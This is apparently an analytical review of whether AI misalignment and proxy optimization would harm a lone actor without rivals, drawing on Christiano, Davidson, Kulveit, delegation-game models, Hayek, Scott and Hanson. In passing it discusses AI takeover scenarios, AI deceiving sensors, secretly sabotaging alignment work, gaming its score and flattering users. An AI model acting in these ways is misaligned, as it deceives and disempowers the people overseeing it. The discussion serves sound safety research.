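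Kosoy objected to the Production Web on similar grounds, seeing it as the usual problem of one AI and one owner. If she's right, a scenario full of competing companies gives no reason to think a company without competitors would be safe. Critch tried to resist this conclusion with his story of the automated chief executive.

Kosoy did think that having several actors could create extra problems. AI systems that faithfully serve different people might end up like the owners of the fish farms. An aligned AI might also have to compete with unaligned AI already in use, and would then have to be made safe without any loss of performance. She suspected that this is strictly impossible, and that aligned AI needs a significant head start. A sole developer has that head start automatically, so it can accept some loss of performance, but it still has to know how to align an AI.

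In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of the threat described in Kulveit and colleagues' paper either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few humans. He thinks there are coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power even though people have solved the technical problem of alignment, but he guesses that these are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He describes the post as rough notes from a couple of days' work, so the number is best read as "much less likely."

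Davidson argues that when AI does all the work, people stop earning wages, but some still own the companies and the computers, and aligned AI can invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give people the money. Perhaps dozens of people run the leading countries and AI companies, and they could ask an honest AI whether they were about to lose control. Davidson finds it hard to see why they would carry on if the answer was yes. He worries about concentrated power because they might not share what they kept with anyone else.

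This means that how a single actor fares depends more on whether its AI is aligned than on whether it has rivals. Misaligned AI would be dangerous even for a world ruler. Aligned AI would probably serve the ruler well, but the ruler's subjects might still fare badly.

Davidson also tried to build the best case for the other side, and found it more convincing than he had expected. It assumes AI that doesn't seek power but doesn't fully serve people either. It also assumes heavy competition, with about 20 leading AI companies, several geopolitical blocs, and hundreds of firms adapting AI for particular customers. Sellers do well by offering AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term risks. People come to think this is fine, partly because it justifies what they are already doing. More careful people launch fewer AI companies, and their share of the economy shrinks. Most of this pressure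 would disappear with a single seller that didn't need to please anyone. Although Davidson puts most of the blame on misalignment, his best version of a *gradual* failure depends heavily on rivals.

Davidson doubts that such halfway alignment would last. People would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a human. If these systems were aligned enough to make progress, each generation could help to align the next. If they weren't, the work would stall, either because the AI was secretly sabotaging it or because the AI cared only about getting a good score. Davidson thinks people would probably notice if the AI cared only about its score. That is a reason for optimism about a single actor too, as long as it's willing to check for the problem.

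### What "aligned" has to mean

Jan Kulveit, first author of the paper Davidson was criticizing, replied that whether Davidson is right depends on what "aligned" means. He proposed an ordinary standard, under which an AI is aligned if it "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wants without doing something egregiously bad. He argued that convincing versions of gradual disempowerment don't require misalignment in that sense and don't have to end with a few people in power. He would accept Davidson's claim only if "aligned" meant something far more demanding, such as doing what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

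Davidson replied that he disagreed even under the ordinary standard. If AI met that standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. He was less sure about a case where the AI resolved conflicts quite badly and hid this. Clarifying the definition showed where the two disagree but didn't settle the argument.

Kulveit's main reason is that AI systems inside an institution will serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name. Centuries ago the king had a lot of say over customs and could spend the money, but he no longer has that power. Kulveit thinks a government's AI could turn today's politicians into similar figureheads who sign documents but have no real power. The alternative is AI that answers to one person, such as the president, which would be a move toward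 dictatorship.

This problem doesn't need a foreign rival, so a world government could face it too. It also combines easily with the problem of bad proxies. An AI that raises test scores for a ministry can meet Kulveit's ordinary standard even if children learn less, just like the AI that serves a police chief who wants better statistics. Calling this misalignment requires a stricter standard, under which the AI has to serve the children.

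The comparison with kings is weaker than it looks. Another commenter pointed out that English kings didn't lose their power in a subtle process that nobody noticed. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Later monarchs gave up their remaining power with these examples in mind. Davidson also asked why officials wouldn't see the danger coming and change the AI's goals. He added that an AI loyal to the state might be expected to pursue the state's formal goals, which include protecting its people. Kulveit thinks leaders already serve their institutions more than they direct them. If that's true, they may not try very hard to take back control.

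### How much would be lost

People who argue about whether a single actor would fail may mean different things by failure. A government might lose some of what it values, for example if its schools taught children to pass tests at the expense of curiosity. It might lose much of what it values if it spent fifty years directing most of the economy toward misleading targets. Or it might lose control permanently and be unable to change course even after discovering the mistake.

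The argument's opening premises support its mildest claim well, that AI trained on an incomplete measure will probably neglect some of what the measure leaves out, whoever owns it. To conclude that the loss would be large, we must also assume that the measure misses much of what matters and that people rely heavily on the AI without noticing this. To conclude that people would lose control permanently, we must further assume that something prevents them from taking the AI's jobs away from it.

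One commenter on an overview of AI risks argued that optimizing what is easy to measure would be catastrophic only if the AI sought power. If AI doesn't resist, people can still improve it even when the economy depends on it completely. For instance, YouTube's recommendation algorithm started out maximizing clicks, and YouTube later changed it to learn from human feedback. The commenter went through Clarke's five ways for the situation to become permanent and found none that would be catastrophic without power-seeking AI, unless the real problem was that the companies themselves had bad values. The commenter accepted that bad incentives and honest disagreement are real difficulties, but saw no reason for them to be much worse in a few hundred years than now.

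A respondent to this comment agreed that AI seeking power is the main way the problem would become permanent. Otherwise, the respondent saw "you get what you measure" as an obstacle to using AI for things without quick feedback, such as improving governance. They called this "a missed opportunity to do better" and grouped it with failures of the education system. On this view, a single actor with bad targets and obedient AI would waste a lot of potential, but could always do better later.

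Others think the worry requires fewer assumptions than this. In a separate discussion, one commenter argued that training on human approval already rewards AI for deceiving people, whether or not it seeks power. They also expected AI to end up running large parts of the world simply because that is profitable. Together, these claims make a large loss more plausible, because people could be wrong about most of what was happening. But they don't show that people couldn't recover if they found out.

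In an interview with Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, Christiano estimated that failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse. That figure is an average, so a certain loss of 15% and a 15% chance of losing everything would give the same result. A single actor that is still in charge can try to reduce a partial loss, but it can't undo a total one. Christiano said in the same interview that the worst possible failure of alignment would destroy close to 100% of humanity's potential.

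He also gave Filan two reasons it might be hard to take work back from AI. First, there may be no other way to get things done nearly as efficiently, so opting out could be a very hard coordination problem. A single actor wouldn't face the coordination problem, but it would still have to accept being much poorer. Second, the AI may already be too powerful to replace. If there are 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems with human-level abilities, the AI systems may control the machinery that people would use to hand the work to someone else. Getting rid of foreign rivals after that point wouldn't help.

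Christiano's default picture of the result is a very rich person who still has all their money on paper and keeps giving instructions to subordinates, but nothing really happens. The person doesn't know whom to talk to and can't find out what is going on or who is responsible.

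## The view that both causes are needed

In 2021, Rohin Shah read Critch's Production Web and Christiano's story of the deceived sensors and thought they were quite similar. Critch tells his mainly as a failure to coordinate, and Christiano tells his as a failure of alignment. Shah thought each story needed both failures, because he didn't find it very plausible if people removed either one or just made it much less severe.

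Critch ended up close to this position. He told Christiano that the problem was failing to cooperate *on alignment*, and that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano replied that they broadly agreed. Shah guessed that technical researchers would do somewhat more good by working on alignment, but he thought which topic a person found interesting mattered more.

If Shah is right, a single actor is in a fairly good position, because one of the two failures is missing. But he was judging two stories that both unfold over years in a world full of competing companies. There might be an equally plausible story about a lone government.

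### Why anyone would trust a misaligned AI

Carl Shulman, who took part in the same discussion, explained how the two causes might combine. A misaligned AI can't do catastrophic damage until people give it enough freedom to act, and people don't normally give much freedom to a system they have reason to distrust. Shulman thought competition was the main reason they would give such systems "long enough leashes." For example, a bank that suspects its trading AI of hiding losses could restrict the AI to small trades while the bank investigates, but that gets much harder if other banks' AI systems are taking its clients.

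Shulman gave poor alignment more weight than competition. He thought reasonably good alignment, meaning AI that tries to help its owner and doesn't lie to them or murder them, would remove most of the risk even in a competitive world. His argument relies on a few governments having most of the power. He put the combined economies of the US, its NATO allies and Japan at over $40 trillion and China's at over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion, and noted that AI and computing were even more concentrated. Honest AI advisers would tell these governments' leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. The leaders could then force companies to slow down, and accept a large loss of performance while staying ahead of smaller countries. Shulman compared this to avoiding nuclear war rather than to cutting carbon emissions, because the leaders would be saving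 their own lives.

We can't test this argument by removing competition, because it is about rivals whose AI serves them well. Shulman conceded that the US and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. The balance could also change if AI let tiny companies or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

Another commenter offered a counterexample in which several countries hand military decisions to AI. The systems are mostly aligned but bad at bargaining. They make hair-trigger threats and convince their leaders, in good faith, that this is the best strategy. Something then triggers the threats, and the war moves too fast for people to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much power to such incompetent systems, and he expected AI that powerful to forecast the danger. The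 commenter answered that leaders, especially if rushed, might assume that AI that beats people at most things is good at this too. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Shulman's objection is a reason to think such a war is less likely, but it doesn't rule one out, so rivalry plus incompetence might be enough for a catastrophe without misalignment.

### A small flaw that rivalry makes worse

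Someone else in the discussion imagined two AI systems that care 90% about human values and 10% about controlling resources. Each is nearly aligned, yet competition between them could leave the Earth uninhabitable.

For example, suppose each AI can seize ten units of resources from the other, but doing so harms people by one unit. The AI values the ten units at 1 and counts the harm as 0.9, so it gains 0.1 by seizing them. If both do this, the seizures cancel out and people suffer two units of harm. Each AI ends up at −1.8, worse than if neither had seized anything. But an AI that held back while the other seized resources would end up at −1.9, so neither has a reason to stop alone.

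Both causes are necessary here, because an AI that cared only about human values would never seize resources, and an AI without a rival would have nobody to seize them from. But the rival is necessary only because the resources come from it. A lone AI that could take ten units from the public, with the same one unit of harm, would do so for the same reason.

The commenter also saw problems with the example. AI systems that bargain this badly might not be very good at acquiring resources either. And an AI that chose its actions by predicting what people would approve of wouldn't get into this fight, since nobody would approve of the result.

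### Two cars and two passengers

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, put both causes into one mathematical model. In it, people (*principals*) delegate tasks to machines (*agents*). Each principal has exactly one agent, and only the agents act. Principals and agents both have preferences about the outcome, written as payoffs, and an agent's payoffs can differ from its principal's.

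In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the Autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 for the Autobahn or 2 for the beachfront. If both take the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the Autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The cars' payoffs are therefore as follows, with the first car's listed first:

| | Second car takes the Autobahn | Second car takes the beachfront |
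|---|---|---|
| **First car takes the Autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes the beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the Autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they took different routes and swapped over many trips, they would average 4 each. If each car's goals exactly match its passengers' goals, the cars are perfectly aligned, but the passengers still lose out because the cars don't take turns.

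Now suppose the first passenger prefers the sea, valuing the beachfront at 6 and the Autobahn at 2, with the same penalties for congestion. Her car still takes the Autobahn and gets stuck in traffic, which leaves her with −1 and the other passenger with 3. If her car were aligned with her preferences, it would take the beachfront, which would clear the traffic and give both passengers 6.

If we remove the other car instead, her car drives her down an empty Autobahn and she gets 2, which is better than −1 but much worse than the 6 she would get from an aligned car. For a passenger who loves the Autobahn and has an aligned car, the rival is the only problem, and removing it raises the payoff from 3 to 6.

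### What the theorem guarantees

The main result, Theorem 1, puts a ceiling on how much the principals can lose. Their loss is the best average payoff they could have had minus the average they actually get. With the symbols slightly simplified, the theorem is:

Loss ≤ (4K/n) × Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(N − E) + (1 − CC)(B − N)] + R

Here n is the number of principals, and K is a constant that depends on how we measure differences between preferences. IAᵢ is the alignment between principal i and their agent, which is 1 if they have the same preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. The weight mᵢ reflects how strongly principal i cares about the outcome.

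The expression in square brackets measures how well the agents do by their own standards. B is the best average payoff they could reach together. N is their average payoff in their worst Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. For the two cars, B is 4 and N is 3. E is the corresponding worst case when the agents also make mistakes. CC measures their ability to cooperate. If they make no mistakes, CC is the share of the gap between N and B that they are sure to close. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale.

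R covers unequal weighting. Suppose one passenger is rushing to the hospital, so her payoff from every outcome is ten times her car's. The car is still perfectly aligned with her, because multiplying all her payoffs by ten doesn't change which outcomes she prefers. If the cars split up, their average payoff is 4 whichever one takes the Autobahn. But the passengers' average payoff is 31 if her car takes it and only 13 if the other car does. So cars that are perfectly aligned and cooperative could still make the wrong choice.

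With one principal and one agent, about half of the formula disappears:

| Part of the ceiling | Source of the loss | With one principal and one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) | Agents want something different from their principals | Remains |
| N − E | Agents make mistakes | Remains, unless the agent is perfectly capable |
| (1 − CC)(B − N) | Agents fail to cooperate | Vanishes, because there is nobody to cooperate with |
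| R | Agents give the principals the wrong weights | Vanishes, because there is only one principal |

Removing rivals therefore leaves the misalignment term in place. Making the agent more capable reduces its mistakes, but not the difference between its goals and its principal's.

A world government fits the one-principal case only if we treat it as a single person with a single machine. The weighting problem returns if we count its citizens as principals, because its AI might serve some of them at the expense of others. The cooperation problem can also return if each department has its own AI, even when the departments want almost the same thing.

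Sourbut and colleagues prove a version of this last point with the Traveler's Dilemma. In a common version, an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim between $2 and $100. It pays both the lower claim, plus $2 for whoever made it and minus $2 for the other. The owners' payments never differ by more than $4, so their interests are very close. But each gains by claiming slightly less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2. As the number of possible claims grows, the owners' preferences become nearly identical, while their loss at equilibrium approaches the largest possible.

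### When every agent is aligned

The model also covers the case of several rivals with good AI. Lemma 2 uses a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the players might average 0.99 if both cooperate and 0.01 if both betray. If both agents are perfectly aligned with their principals, and each chooses its best response to the other, they betray each other and average 0.98 less than if they had cooperated. By changing the payoffs, we can bring this loss as close to 1 as we like.

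This result is a serious problem for the view that aligning each AI with its owner is *always* enough, but it assumes that the agents can't strike a deal. Perfect cooperators would reach 0.99, so we still need to know how well real AI systems would bargain. Vanessa Kosoy, who had objected to the Production Web, suggested that people could ask an aligned but uncooperative AI to design a cooperative one. She also thought such systems would have a reason to make themselves more cooperative if there was even a small chance that others would do the same. If she is right, solving alignment might largely solve cooperation too.

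### Two different claims about "both"

Sourbut and colleagues conclude that good outcomes generally require solving *all* of these problems. This leads to nearly the opposite advice from Shah's, though the two views may sound alike. Shah thinks the disaster needs both failures, so fixing either should prevent it. In the theorem, the terms are added together, so any one of them may be enough to cause a loss, and ruling out every loss means fixing all of them.

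Shah's view and the theorem can both be right, because Shah was talking about a catastrophe and the theorem is about falling short of the best possible result. A lone government with somewhat misaligned AI could miss a lot of what it wanted without anything like the end of Christiano's story. The model doesn't support the idea that misalignment is harmless without rivals, but it doesn't show that it would be disastrous either.

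A ceiling on the loss does not determine how large the loss will be. If the ceiling is low, the principals are safe, but if it is high, they might still lose little, by luck. For example, a self-driving car might take the Autobahn because the surface is smooth, and its passenger might be happy with that because she is late for work.

To see what usually happens, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. The principals' average payoff rose with every measure, and alignment mattered more than capabilities. Sourbut and colleagues attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to a thousand outcomes, although the ceiling became less informative. Random games aren't much like arms races or markets, so these results are only weak evidence about which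 problem matters more in the real world.

The model also treats alignment and cooperation as independent. Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any fixed values of three of their four measures, there is a game in which the fourth takes any value. This shows that every combination is possible, but not how common each one is. People can be tall and light or short and heavy, but taller people still tend to weigh more. Alignment and cooperation could be correlated too, because a company racing its rivals might cut its testing short and release a less aligned AI.

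Rivals could make an owner want an AI with preferences different from its own. A company might choose a negotiating AI that hates compromise, because suppliers will then make better offers. The model mostly leaves this out because it doesn't focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents. If competition causes misalignment in either of these ways, removing rivals would also reduce the term that seems to remain with only one principal.

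### How much competition each scenario needs

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven scenarios in which AI takes control, which depend on competition to very different degrees. Competition matters least when a single AI suddenly becomes far more capable than people. A race might have encouraged its developer to skimp on safety, but once the AI exists, it takes over before anyone has time to respond. For the scenario in Part I of Christiano's post, Clarke and Martin think competition is probably necessary to explain why deployment continues after some people have pointed out the danger.

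In a follow-up, Sammy Martin argued that slow takeover stories use competition to explain why people didn't stop the takeover, while fast ones use speed. A takeover that lasts a few days needs no further explanation, but one that lasts ten years does. So the view that both causes are needed fits slow failures much better than fast ones. The need for competition is also partly a matter of degree, because Martin thought that with weaker competition, a disaster would require more capable AI or a harder alignment problem.

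These judgments are rough. Clarke and Martin thought the story of the deceived sensors probably needed somewhat more competition than Part I (or faster progress in AI), because its visible accidents give people more reason to stop. Martin later wrote that the story assumes less competition, because its characters work together more to fix mistakes. Clarke and Martin also cite a survey that asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance how likely different scenarios would be if AI had caused an existential catastrophe. On average, respondents gave 16% to the sudden rise of a single AI, 18% to Part I, and 16% to Part II of Christiano's post, in which AI systems seek influence for themselves. The rest went to war, misuse and other scenarios. So these researchers didn't treat either fast or slow takeovers as the only serious possibility.

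Martin also used "competitive pressures" broadly, to cover lobbying and honest uncertainty about the danger as well as races between companies and states. Clarke had earlier separated competition from lobbying and honest disagreement, and a world government could face the last two.

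## The view that removing rivals makes the failure worse

There are reasons to think that removing a single actor's rivals would do harm, although so far it has seemed either helpful or irrelevant. Without rivals, the actor might know less about what people value and so rely more on proxies. It might also find it harder to discover that a proxy had stopped working. And even excellent proxies might track only what the actor itself wanted.

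### What a center can't collect

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the argument about knowledge during a debate over whether governments should plan whole economies. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he says that if one mind had all the relevant facts, finding the best use of a country's resources would be a problem of pure logic. But no one mind has them, because millions of people each know a little about their own circumstances. For example, a shipper knows which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about short-lived opportunities.

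Facts like these are hard to send to a planner. A ministry's table of available shipping has to group together ships that differ in location and quality, and a ship's usefulness may depend on those differences. Hayek concludes that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics," so a planner has to leave the decisions that depend on it to the "man on the spot." That man can learn what he needs to know about everyone else from prices. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of people use less of it without knowing why.

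The argument covers values as well as facts, because Hayek thinks only individuals know how much each of their goals matters to them. Suppose a family would give up a lot to live near a grandparent. If there are many employers and landlords, the family can act on this by turning down a better job in another city. A planner who assigns homes has to use a measure like floor space per person. On this view, a single actor would depend more on proxies.

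In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture, Hayek adds that competition uncovers facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. Nobody would hold a race if they already knew who would win. Much of what people know is an ability to spot opportunities, which they couldn't write down for a government agency. In an organization, he argues, only the managers' knowledge affects decisions, and everyone has to serve a single ranking of goals.

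Hayek's argument is against central direction, which isn't quite the same as having no rivals. A world government could leave most decisions to local people and let thousands of businesses compete. It would still be a single actor, but it would lose much less of their knowledge. His argument applies more directly to a monopoly or a state that runs everything itself.

Hayek admitted that nobody can test his theory in the cases that matter, because checking how many useful facts competition had found would require already knowing those facts. He thought history showed clearly enough that societies with competition discover more of these facts. He may be right about producing goods, but the historical record is weaker evidence that competition protects values nobody measures. He also conceded that markets don't generally meet the needs most people consider more important before they meet less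 important ones.

Markets reward only what buyers can observe and afford. In Alexander's coffee example, a grower who knows his pesticide makes customers sick has the kind of local knowledge Hayek had in mind, but competition gives him a reason to keep it to himself.

### Making the world easier to measure

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes rulers who rearrange what they govern so that they can measure it. His main example is forestry in Prussia and Saxony from the late eighteenth century. Officials valued forests mainly for timber revenue. In one early survey, assistants walked side by side through a sample plot and marked each tree with a nail whose color showed its size. They then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians calculated how much wood a standard tree contained, and foresters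 drew up tables that predicted the yield of whole forests.

Then foresters began to plant forests that fitted the tables. They cleared the underbrush and grew Norway spruce or Scotch pine of the same age in straight rows. Villagers lost grazing, food and medicines, but the first crop, which could take eighty years to mature, yielded excellent timber. Production fell with the second crop, by 20% to 30% according to a forester's estimate that Scott quotes. The first spruces had apparently relied on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Foresters put up nest boxes for the missing birds and brought in ant colonies, which schoolchildren looked after, but they kept planting a single species. These fixes resemble the patches in Part I of Christiano's post, which also leave the main target in place.

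Jacob Levy (2010) points out in *Letters Department* that Scott's planners, unlike Hayek's, respond to a lack of information by reshaping society until they can know what they need for their own purposes, and that they often succeed. Their success makes a bad proxy harder to notice. A table based on a standard tree predicts timber yields better when all the trees are alike, so a king who checked only whether his forecasts came true would have felt reassured.

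Scott gives another example in an essay for Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010). From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside. The count was a good guide to a house's size until peasants began building houses with as few openings as possible. Scott thinks their health suffered for more than a century. The state could recover its lost revenue by raising the tax on each opening, so it had little reason to look for a better measure.

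In forestry, rivals copied the mistake. France, England and the United States all adopted German methods, and the profits from the first crop were so large that few people tried to bring back mixed forests. By the time the damage was obvious, German forestry was the world standard. Scott also thinks that large-scale capitalism simplifies the world just as much as the state does, except that "for capitalists, simplification must pay." In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, the economist Brad DeLong (1999) wrote that every economist would read Scott's book as the last stage of the long campaign against central planning by the Austrian school, to which Hayek belonged. But Scott explicitly denies in the introduction that he is making a case for Hayek's unregulated markets.

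Scott thinks the worst disasters, such as forced collectivization in Russia, require four conditions: a state simplifies society to administer it, its planners have too much faith in rational design, it is willing to use force, and its people are too weak to resist. The absence of foreign rivals isn't on the list, and he thinks the same ambitions could lead to useful reforms where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens. A world government with strong courts and unions might therefore avoid the worst disasters. A singleton in Bostrom's sense, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy, would more easily meet the last two conditions.

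More measurement can sometimes help the people a ruler can't see. In *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010), a reply to Scott, DeLong describes a Roman landlord, Flavius Apion, whose hired thugs beat up tenants who displeased him. The emperor Justinian wanted to stop this sort of thing, but Apion also headed his bureaucracy. A ruler who could see the countryside for himself might have protected the tenants.

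### Could AI collect what planners couldn't?

In his 1968 lecture, Hayek granted that an economy could produce more if everyone's knowledge could be gathered in one place and entered into a computer, but he thought there was no known way to do this. AI makes the idea less far-fetched. A planner's AI could read millions of complaints without first sorting them into categories, and it could follow every steamer hour by hour. It wouldn't have to lump unlike things together as a statistician does. This is a strong reply to Hayek's 1945 argument.

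It works less well against the argument about discovery. An AI could interview the shipper at length and still not learn what he would do if a new route opened, because he doesn't know yet. It could open the route and see, but then the planner would be running experiments on a huge scale instead of collecting information. People may also hide what they know. Scott's essay describes local elites who kept their communities hard to understand to resist outside demands. A village that expects to be taxed more after a good harvest has a reason to mislead the AI too.

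AI could solve much of Hayek's problem and still make a bad proxy more dangerous. Even complete information wouldn't settle how to weigh living near a grandparent against having a larger apartment. And if the AI's job is to raise a score, better local knowledge gives it more ways to do so. For example, an AI that knew what every household feared would be very good at getting people to report that they felt safe.

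### Comparing and leaving

Rivals also give people something to compare with. Suppose each of ten countries has a 10% chance of adopting a measure of good schooling that ruins its schools. If they choose independently, the chance that all ten get it wrong is one in ten billion. A world government that picks one measure for everybody has a 10% chance of ruining every school.

If the countries are equally large, the expected share of children in ruined schools is 10% in both cases. Rivals don't reduce the average damage at first, but they help afterward because parents can see that children across the border are doing better, and can move there or demand the same at home. Scott compares a diverse forest to a merchant who sends out ships of many designs and can expect most of them to reach port, while a merchant who uses a single design risks losing the whole fleet.

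This advantage shrinks if the countries copy each other, as they did with spruce forests. Comparison can also spread a bad proxy, because parents who can see only test scores will choose the school that gave up everything else to raise scores. But parents don't always need a published measure to decide to leave. A family can take their daughter out of a school because she comes home miserable, even though nobody has defined misery or collected data on it.

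A single actor could reproduce some of this. It could let provinces run their schools differently, let families move between them, and track several measures in case one improved while the others got worse. It could even assign policies at random, which rival countries almost never do, and so learn more from each comparison.

An actor can learn from these experiments only about the outcomes it observes. Scott notes that the uniform forests were much easier to experiment on than the old ones, since foresters could vary the fertilizer while nearly everything else stayed the same. But they couldn't have foreseen problems with the second crop from a short trial that recorded only timber yield. An actor in sole charge can also end an experiment that embarrasses it, whereas it couldn't end an embarrassing success in a rival country, which could go on for decades.

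### Cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson makes a related argument about norms, such as how many children people want and whom they admire. In *Our Big Oops* (2025), he compares culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver corrects its course fast enough for the speed and the bends. In his view, natural selection among cultures used to provide this correction. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, and the world's population took about a thousand years to double. When one culture drifted into harmful habits, its neighbors soon replaced it.

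Since then, in Hanson's account, those cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into one dominant global elite culture. Cultures hardly ever die now because of peace and wealth, while the world economy doubles in less than twenty years. Variety and selection have therefore declined while conditions change faster. He thinks technology and business practices still improve quickly because a single company can try something new and profit from it. Shared norms are harder to change because people who break them alone suffer for it. A world government would probably weaken selection further, since it would have no neighbors to replace it.

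His main example is falling fertility. He projects that the world's population and economy will peak and decline, and that small, insular religious groups such as the Amish, which double about every twenty years, could dominate the world in a few centuries. He also lists mental illness, overregulation and overspending on medicine. These are weaker evidence, because people can dislike them without agreeing that weak selection is the cause.

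Hanson uses "maladaptive" to mean bad for a culture's survival and spread, which is different from bad for what people value. On Alexander's island, the rats that gave up art were better adapted than the rats that kept making it. Selection among cultures would remove some harmful norms, but it would also remove any cherished norm that did too much harm to a culture's survival or spread. Hanson replies that people who want to achieve anything through their descendants need those descendants to survive. This gives them a reason to care about adaptation, but not a reason to care only about adaptation.

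Cultures may have other ways to correct themselves. A country whose crops keep failing can breed better ones without waiting for a neighbor to take over. This works well when people can see the harm and agree on its cause, but less well for the norms Hanson worries about most, whose effects take generations to appear.

Hanson also sees problems with adding more rivalry. *Our Big Oops* describes splitting the world into many insular groups as hard to enforce and very harmful to innovation. In *The End of Culture*, he calls this option terrible or infeasible, and now thinks the most promising fixes would replace accidental variation and selection with deliberate steering. A single actor could in principle do the steering, but it would again have to choose proxies to judge which norms were working. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* suggests a more competitive answer, in which capitalism among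 AI systems drives cultural evolution strongly enough to end the drift. In October 2026, Hanson warned that civilizations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation.

### Whose values survive

Even if a single actor avoided all these problems and got exactly what it wanted, everyone else could still be badly off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe this danger for AGI, meaning AI that does practically all intellectual work much better than people. They define alignment as a match between an AI's goals and those of some group. Members of the group can use the AI for their own benefit. The AI gives no weight to the aims of anyone outside the group, so there is no limit to how badly it might frustrate those aims.

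Suppose a ruler wants a loyal army and a magnificent capital. His AI delivers both, reports honestly on the cost, and takes the villagers' grain to pay for it. The ruler's measures rise as he gets more of what he wants, so no proxy has failed. Better statistics on hunger wouldn't help the villagers if he didn't care about hunger. Some writers therefore call this outcome concentration of power, which Davidson considered much more likely than gradual disempowerment if AI is aligned.

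One way to tell the two apart is to imagine showing the ruler everything his measures leave out. If he is horrified and changes course, he was relying on a bad proxy, but if he doesn't care, the problem is that he is in charge. Both problems occurred in the German forests. Villagers lost their grazing and medicines as soon as the spruces went in, because the crown wasn't trying to protect them. The crown's own loss came with the second crop, because its yield tables had left out the soil.

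Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think aligned AI has to lead to this outcome, because if A includes every being whose interests matter morally, nobody with a moral claim is left out. So they reject the argument that alignment is dangerous by definition. They think the tension between misalignment and misuse depends in practice on the techniques and on who controls them.

They think the tension is probably real in practice. People can't carry out a long plan to seize power with an AI that ignores their instructions, so techniques that make AI follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful to a tyrant. Developers can often use the same techniques to retrain a system toward different goals, so an AI that began by serving everybody might end up serving whoever controls its training. This matters especially with a sole developer, because no outside system of similar power would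 exist to resist it.

Having rivals doesn't guarantee that everyone's values count, though. People with little money have little influence in markets, or as Scott puts it, "money talks, not people." Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that sharing an AGI among several people is also dangerous, because each of them might use it against everyone else. A world government accountable to its citizens might treat more people fairly than a dozen companies accountable to their shareholders.

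It also matters how the rivals disappear. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think easing the race between AI developers would probably reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse, since a race encourages recklessness of every kind. But they warn that putting powerful AI in a few hands risks a massive concentration of power, which makes catastrophic misuse more likely. An agreement that slowed every developer would ease the race without handing control to one of them. Merging all the developers would end the race, but it would give whoever ran the merged company far more power over everyone else.

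## What happens when one optimizer pursues an incomplete measure

An actor without rivals will still have to tell an AI what to aim for, and will probably leave something out. A mathematical model can isolate the effect of that omission because it can include only one person and one machine.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a human who can change the world only through a robot. She cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are scarce, so beyond some point she can have more of one attribute only by accepting less of another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. She gives the robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as resources allow.

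Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Ad revenue is easy to measure, while community well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

### From 14 to 20 and back

Suppose total value is A + B + C + D. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell represent users' limited attention by requiring the squares of the four numbers to add up to at most 100. The starting point below and the floor of zero for each attribute are made up for illustration. The robot maximizes A + B and uses up spare resources before it takes anything from C or D.

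| A, B, C, D | Proxy (A + B) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 5, 5 | 4 | 14 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6, 6, 3.7, 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The squares at the start add up to 58, so the robot can raise A and B for a while without lowering anything else. This takes total value to its maximum of 20. The proxy can still rise, so the robot keeps going. Each extra bit of A uses more resources than the last, and each bit of C that the robot gives up frees fewer. At (7, 7, 1, 1), a small increase in A requires giving up seven times as much C. The designers would never accept that trade, but the robot makes it because C isn't in the proxy.

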